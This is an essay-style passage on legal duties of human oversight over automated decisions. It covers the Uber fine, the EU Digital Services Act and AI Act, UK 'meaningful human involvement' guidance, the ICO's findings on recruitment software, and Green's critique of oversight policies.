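In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system had automatically suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine, so the courts may still reduce or cancel it.

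The fine is especially important for act-first systems because it covers temporary suspensions. The regulator holds that a provisional action can be a significant decision in itself, since a driver earns nothing through Uber while suspended. Restoring the account a week later doesn't make the suspension lawful. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human" (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026).

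### Complaints to platforms and high-risk AI

The Digital Services Act lets platforms remove posts automatically and requires human involvement only when someone complains. Article 20 requires platforms to decide those complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means.

"Supervision" could mean that a person reads every complaint, or that a manager oversees software that handles most of them. The Act's wording doesn't clearly rule out the second. Having a person briefly read every complaint is feasible. At one minute each, TikTok's 15.4 million EU complaints in the second half of 2025 would have taken about 280 full-time staff, though a minute may be too short to understand a video.

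Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

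Awareness is a weak remedy, since the students in the flight simulator followed an aid they knew to be fallible. Article 14 has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that came into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

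| High-risk systems | Date from which Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery | August 2, 2028 |

Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime, so a European employer that uses hiring software already needs either meaningful human review or one of the three exceptions.

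### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

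The change, in effect since February 5, 2026, also made it easier for organisations to use automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

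The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft chapter of guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), sets out what meaningful involvement requires. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
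- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision, before it takes effect, and the organisation should record how the person was involved. Under this test, significant decisions in an act-first system are solely automated, however good the appeals process is. The ICO gives the example of a bank that sets credit limits by software and has someone look at a case only if the customer objects.

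Spot checks don't count either, because no human is involved in the decisions outside the sample. That is a sound test of who made each decision, but it shouldn't discourage organisations from random audits, which serve a different purpose.

The guidance is not yet final. The ICO published the draft on March 31, 2026 and has closed the consultation. It planned to publish the final version in "Winter 2026", and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on November 13, still called the guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming". The older guidance stays available until the final version is published. The new text will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

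### Employers who thought a person was deciding

The ICO has found employers misjudging how automated their hiring decisions are. It spoke with about 30 employers about their recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most said the software only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose who went forward. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes from the evidence that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

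In the ICO's case study, the software labels each candidate red (low-scoring), amber or green, and the manager can read everyone's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person carried them out.

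An overall reversal rate could hide the fact that a manager never read most of the applications. In an invented example, software labels 100 of 1,000 applicants green and 900 red. A manager reads the green applications closely and turns down 60, then rejects all the red ones unread. The manager has reversed 6% of the software's recommendations, which could look like independent judgment. But if 45 of the red applicants deserved an interview, the manager caught none of those mistakes.

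The ICO's finding comes from thirty employers, which aren't a representative sample, and the regulator doesn't report how many candidates managers rejected unread. Still, you would expect the behaviour it describes from someone with hundreds of applications and a few interview slots to fill. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals, which found that 37% automated rejections entirely.

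The finding also casts doubt on official statistics. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites surveys in which 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making. In the same surveys, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs. The assessment suggests the 1% figure is low because many systems still involve people to some degree. But employers who wrongly call their software "decision support" would answer such surveys incorrectly, so the true share is probably higher.

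The ICO says employers can either make human involvement real for every candidate or admit that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. The second option may serve rejected candidates better than a pretended review, because they would learn that software had rejected them and could ask for a person to review the decision.

### Can a duty of human oversight make things worse?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such rules can do harm even when organisations obey them. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and policy documents from around the world. These policies assume that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, but he finds that the vast majority of research suggests people can't do so reliably.

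His second objection follows from this. Suppose a government agency wants to use an error-prone program to decide who gets benefits. If the law bans fully automated decisions, the agency can assign a caseworker to approve each result, then describe the program as safe. The program is no more accurate, but it now attracts less scrutiny. When it wrongly refuses someone, the agency and the company that sold the program can blame the caseworker for missing the error.

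Green would still allow human oversight and government algorithms, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. The agency shouldn't use an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even with a human reviewer. It would also have to provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It would then have to publish the justification and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

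If applied to Poland's job centres, this would have required the ministry to test the profiling before introducing it. A trial with some deliberately wrong profiles could have shown whether counsellors would change them in interviews lasting a few minutes.

The Uber cases are the best reply to Green. Uber defended its software by pointing to its human reviewers, which is the tactic Green warns about. The appeal court was able to reject that defence because the law required real human involvement. The duty of human oversight thus gave the drivers a way to challenge a symbolic review. Without it, they would have needed another ground for objecting that no person had judged their case.

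People also aren't always as poor at oversight as Green suggests. The child protection workers in Allegheny County, for example, did overrule selectively.

This reply is a good reason to keep the duty, but it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence. The regulator fined Uber four years after the last of the conduct it examined, and only because drivers complained. A test before the system went live could have protected people who never complained. Requiring proof first also has a drawback, because caseworkers who decide without an algorithm may make more mistakes than they would with one, and nobody has asked them to prove their accuracy. A fair test would therefore compare people alone, the software alone, and the two together.

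Public approval seems to me the less useful part of Green's proposal. Citizens can judge whether they want software to look for benefit fraud, but they would need the test results, not just a written justification, to tell whether caseworkers will notice the software's errors.

### Does any of these rules require a catch rate?

None of the rules in force or on their way requires an organisation to measure what share of wrong decisions its reviewers catch.

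| Rule | What people must do | What the organisation must show |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Review the decision with real authority to change it | That it complies, with no set measure |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Supervise decisions on complaints | Numbers of complaints and reversals |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Oversee the system and be able to override it | That the design allows effective oversight |
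| UK draft guidance | Take an active part in each decision before it applies | A record of how the person was involved |
| Green's proposal | Carry out the oversight the agency has planned | Evidence that this kind of oversight works |

The AI Act requires developers to state how accurate a high-risk system is, but not how accurate the person and the system are together. The Act's wording allows a strict regulator to argue that oversight can't be called "effective" without testing it, but a developer could equally answer that a clear screen and a stop button are enough.

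The ICO's 2019 post comes closest to a duty to measure human review. It called for regular monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the software and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. Data Protection Report notes that these reviewers' decisions may count as solely automated. Such monitoring would catch someone who approves everything in two seconds, but it measures agreement rather than errors caught, so a reviewer could avoid being flagged by overturning a few decisions at random.

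Organisations even have a reason not to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. If a company plants errors in its reviewers' queue and finds that the reviewers catch 14% of them, it has produced evidence against itself. A competitor that never ran the test can describe the same kind of review as meaningful, with no figure of its own to contradict that.

The GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with its basic principles, including fairness. Regulators could use that duty to ask for test results when a company relies on human review. UK ministers could go further without a new Act, because Article 22D lets them make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

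A fixed minimum catch rate would be a poor rule, since a company could pass by planting obvious errors. A better rule would have an outside body choose the test cases and include both correct and wrong decisions. The company would then publish the results for both kinds and the number of cases each reviewer handled per day.
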